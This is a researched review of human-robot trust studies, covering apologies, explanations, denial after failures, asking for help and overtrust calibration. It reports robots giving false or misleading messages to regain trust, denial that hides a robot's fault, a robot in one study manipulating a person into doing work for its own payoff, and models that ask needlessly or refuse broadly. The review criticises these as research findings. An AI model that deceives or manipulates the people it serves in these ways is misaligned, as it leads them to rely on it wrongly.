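Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after a mistake. In an online simulation, a robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about equally far away. The analysis covered 319 people.

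| What the robot did | Followed it in the emergency |
|---|---|
| Took the direct route, no message | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Took a detour, no message | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Detour, then an empty speech bubble in the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Detour, then an immediate apology | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Detour, then an immediate promise to do better "next time" | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Detour, then an apology in the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
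| Detour, then a promise in the emergency to do better "this time" | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Detour, then "This exit is closer" in the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The counts for the six robots with speech bubbles come from working backwards from the paper's group sizes, significance tests and overall total.

All three messages given during the emergency led significantly more people to follow the robot again than silence did, while the two immediate messages did not. Only the promise gives solid evidence that timing matters, because the two apologies did not differ significantly and the later one did not clearly work better than an empty speech bubble. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because one may never come.

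The researchers also excluded 131 people who failed a check on whether they remembered the robot's message. The remaining participants may have paid more attention to the robot and been more willing to follow it, so the messages may look more persuasive than they were.

None of the messages gave people good evidence that the robot had improved. "This exit is closer" was false, and participants did not try to check it. A robot that was still lost could display the same messages, and they would probably work just as well.

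### Explanations that explain nothing

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added messages from the robot to the online evacuation in which a crowd ran the other way. The robot made mistakes on the way to the meeting room, then asked people to follow it in the emergency and gave some of them a reason. Each group had about 60 people.

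| Robot's message | Followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to follow a robot even when the explanations are uninformative, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither the plain request nor the empty reason significantly raised the rate of following above the 12% seen with no message, and that figure came from an earlier experiment. The empty reason also did hardly better than the plain request, so any effect it had may have come simply from the robot saying something.

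People responded to what the robot said, since the closest-exit message persuaded significantly more of them than the plain request. But both exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message was again misleading. A longer explanation, which mentioned the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

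Neither evacuation experiment can show whether the messages led people to rely on the robot wrongly, because the robot's exit was real and no further away than the alternative. The experiments do show that words can change how many people follow a robot even when the quality of its directions stays the same. Explanations do not always have this effect. In the medication experiment, Wang and colleagues saw overtrust whether the robot explained itself briefly or fully.

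### Robots that seem to care

An experiment with a robotic dog did measure how often people followed wrong answers. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area with the dog for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes. It also either followed the student around and reacted to their finds with a dance or a lowered head, or kept its distance. Each student then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog indicated its answer to each one first. Five of its answers were wrong. The students knew the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

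Students who had worked with an incompetent, distant dog copied fewer of its wrong answers. But students whose incompetent dog had been attentive copied about as many as students with a competent dog did. In interviews, 68% of those with the attentive but incompetent dog described high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the distant, incompetent one. One student said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time."

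The difference in copying was only just significant, and some students may have reached the same wrong answers on their own. Still, the dog's failures were a useful warning, which its attentiveness seems to have cancelled out. Manor and colleagues see such attentiveness as a way to keep people's trust while a robot is still learning, which is also when it is likely to make the most mistakes.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, studied robot apologies that used a facial expression as well as a voice. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that brought them foam bricks and counted the ones left in storage. It succeeded once and failed once at each task. After each failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

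In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and recovered to 65.6 after the apology. The robot regained 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in the counting task. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, which is reasonable because an apology is better evidence of politeness than of competence.

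*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) found that denial preserved trust better than the three other kinds of message a robot gave after failing. In each of 60 rounds of an online hospital task, participants either sent the robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time and gave one kind of message after each failure. The researchers used 16 people's choices to fit a model in which trust is either high or low and can change after each round.

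| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

These estimates are rough because each message followed at most about 60 failures. The study also had no group without a message. A successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, twice as often as the best message did.

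The scoring shows why keeping trust high is a poor goal in itself. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. Sending the robot was therefore worth

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

on average, less than half as much as steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending. According to the model, people with high trust sent it in at least 91% of rounds, and people with low trust in about half. The messages that best preserved trust therefore kept people making the lower-scoring choice, although steering also took effort that the score ignored. Denial has a further problem if the robot really was at fault, because it makes people less likely to recognise the failure as the robot's mistake. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using it dishonestly.

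Some of the extra trust people place in a responsive robot may be deserved. In Heron and Lau's *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people solved puzzles with a small talking robot. One version answered questions plainly, while a responsive version also offered encouragement and help when people seemed stuck. Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, the responsive version scored 67 against 39 on one trust scale and 77 against 59 on another. Task accuracy hardly differed (66% against 60%), but the responsive version gave helpful guidance in more of its turns (84% against 68%), so people had some reason to rate it higher. When Heron and Lau included five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the effect on trust shrank by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

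### Counting both kinds of mistake

Research on AI advice is further ahead than robot research in separating good reliance from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, counts people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Even so, many studies of AI advice cover only over-reliance or only under-reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that explicitly measure over-reliance, and only eight of them also explicitly measure under-reliance.

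Measuring undertrust and overtrust separately can change which remedy makes sense. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A general warning not to trust the AI could easily have made these teams do worse. But when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, they misled more than 10% of the teams that had started out right, so a warning about agreement between systems might have helped.

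In a tutoring task, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. These studies did not use robots, but their method would suit tests of robots that apologise or explain themselves. Half of the participants would work with a robot that had fixed its fault, and the other half with one that only said it had.

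### Making people take over

Some measures aim to keep people involved rather than to win back their trust. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) starts from the observation that people treat a robot's actions as honest evidence of its goals. In its example, a robot and a person set a table, and each gets a higher payoff if the other carries the plates. If the robot brings only one plate, a trusting person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and brings the rest. In one version of the example, this raises the robot's payoff from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers the person's from 4 to 2.

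They then tested a helpful use of the same trick. Ten people used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart, with a virtual robot that could also push the cart. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make the person take over. People put in significantly more effort with the unbalancing robot, but the pendulum spent less time upright.

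The study did not measure whether the extra effort helped people catch more errors. People also misunderstood the unbalancing robot's goal. When asked whether it wanted to keep the pendulum upright, they rated it 3.45 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the robot that always helped, although both robots had that goal. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well. This approach could be useful in rehabilitation, where too much help stops patients from exercising. It is a poor fit for household robots, because people who misunderstand a robot's goal will find it harder to notice when that goal is wrong.

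### How a robot decides when to ask

A robot can instead ask when it isn't sure what someone means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives the five options scores that add up to 1.

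The robot needs a threshold for how high a score has to be before it takes an option seriously. To set it, the researchers run the model on N example situations in which they know the right option. For each one, they calculate

κ = 1 − score of the right option

so a high κ means the model gave the right option a low score. They choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and sort the values of κ from lowest to highest. The value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is called q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

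With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st value. Suppose it is 0.7, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.3. If it scores washing a cup at 0.6 and refilling it at 0.4, it keeps both and asks the person which to do. If the scores are 0.86 and 0.14, it keeps only washing and does it without asking, even if the person wanted more tea.

The robot won't ask when it is confidently wrong, because the decision to ask depends on the same scores that produced the mistake. The method guarantees only that the right option will be among those kept in about 85% of situations that resemble the examples. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 would make the robot ask about the tea, but it would ask every time it faced that choice, and about six times out of seven the answer would be the one it expected.

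Asking for help raised the success rate of a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. In 50 trials, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot at home might ask less often. Ren and colleagues assume that people always answer correctly, but people who overtrust the robot might not.

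Without such a method, robot planners seldom ask for clarification. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, each with a photograph of the scene. The best model held back or asked for clarification on 39.0% of them, and a model designed for robots did so on 16.5%. When the instruction could refer to several objects, such as "the wooden block" on a table with several blocks, the models usually picked one, and on average they held back or asked only 2.6% of the time.

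Telling the models that they were allowed to hold back raised the robotics model's rate of doing so from 18.2% to 90.8% on a smaller set of instructions. However, the model should have held back on every instruction in the test, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues therefore can't show how many needless questions the new prompt would cause. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tested robots that answer questions about their surroundings, found that prompting and further training brought only superficial gains, because the models relied more on the wording of a question than on visual input.

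### Too many questions and approval by habit

Questions take up people's time, and bad ones can add errors. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and so to more questions. Their robot therefore considers both how easy a question is to answer and how much it would learn from the answer.

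If a robot constantly asks for confirmation, people may also start saying yes without thinking, so more questions can lead to more errors. In an invented example, a robot makes 100 guesses. It is sure of 80, of which two are wrong, and unsure of 20, of which eight are wrong. If it asks only about the 20 and the person corrects nine in ten of the wrong guesses, about three errors remain, two of them among the guesses it was sure of. If it asks about all 100 and the person, saying yes out of habit, corrects only three in ten of the wrong guesses, seven errors remain.

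Carelessly confirming a robot's guess can also mislead it more than staying silent. Suppose the robot is 60% sure of a person's goal and assumes that people approve wrong guesses only 5% of the time. One yes raises its confidence to 97%. If people in fact approve half of all wrong guesses, its confidence should rise only to 75%.

A robot can make careless approval harder by asking "Wash it or refill it?" instead of "Shall I wash it?" But even questions that require a choice can make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers. Everyone then received one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement in their instructions. For example, someone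 who needed a lock installed within a week might say they preferred a professional installer, and the chatbot could recommend one who was not available in time.

People who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were also more likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered than in other parts. They seem to have taken a question about a part as a sign that the chatbot had dealt with it properly. The recommendations reflected their answers, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting more personal recommendations.

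The same thing could happen with a robot. Someone who has just told it which cup to wash may not check whether it also threw away the tea bag. Asking would then prevent some goal errors, but people would catch a smaller share of the rest. This has not been tested with robots, but the risk is greatest for a robot that asks a few good questions and then works alone.

### Showing confidence and discouraging overtrust

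A robot can also show how sure it is and leave people to decide when to check. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), robots can do this by showing a score on a screen or by hesitating as they move. A score is more precise, but people have to look at it and know what it means. Most methods also reduce uncertainty to a single number or gesture, so people can't tell whether the robot is unsure of its grip on the cup or its guess about the tea.

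Such signals help only if they match the robot's accuracy. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), researchers made a robot seem unsure by slowing its speech by 10% and adding pauses, head tilts and half-closed eyes. A designer can add these signals whether or not the robot has any reason for doubt. Even a display that accurately reports the robot's confidence has the same weakness as KnowNo, because when the robot is wrong but its confidence is high, the display will encourage people to stop watching it.

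*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing overtrust by having the robot reveal the conditions in which it may fail, and reducing undertrust by having it demonstrate what it can do. Telling an owner that the robot often misreads cups left by the sink is more useful than a general warning, because the owner can check those cups without checking everything else. The paper adds that the most important case is a person who overtrusts a robot after many uneventful handovers, which single-session experiments can't capture.

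Penn State's *CAREER: No Time to Explain* is a $500,000 project, running from June 2021 to May 2027, to develop robots that prevent overtrust in emergencies. Its researchers want to find out what leads people to trust a robot too much, build robots that can recognise overtrust from a person's behaviour, and design commands and explanations that correct it. The planned robots would assert authority as well as explain themselves. In the experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, mentioning the robot's emergency role made people more likely to follow it, so a robot meant to reduce overtrust will also need messages that can make people hold back.

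To recognise overtrust, a robot also needs information about its own reliability. Following it closely through smoke is sensible when it can lead the person out, but dangerous otherwise. A robot with a faulty map can't distinguish these cases by watching the person, but it could still tell them that it got lost ten minutes ago and that there is a marked exit behind them.
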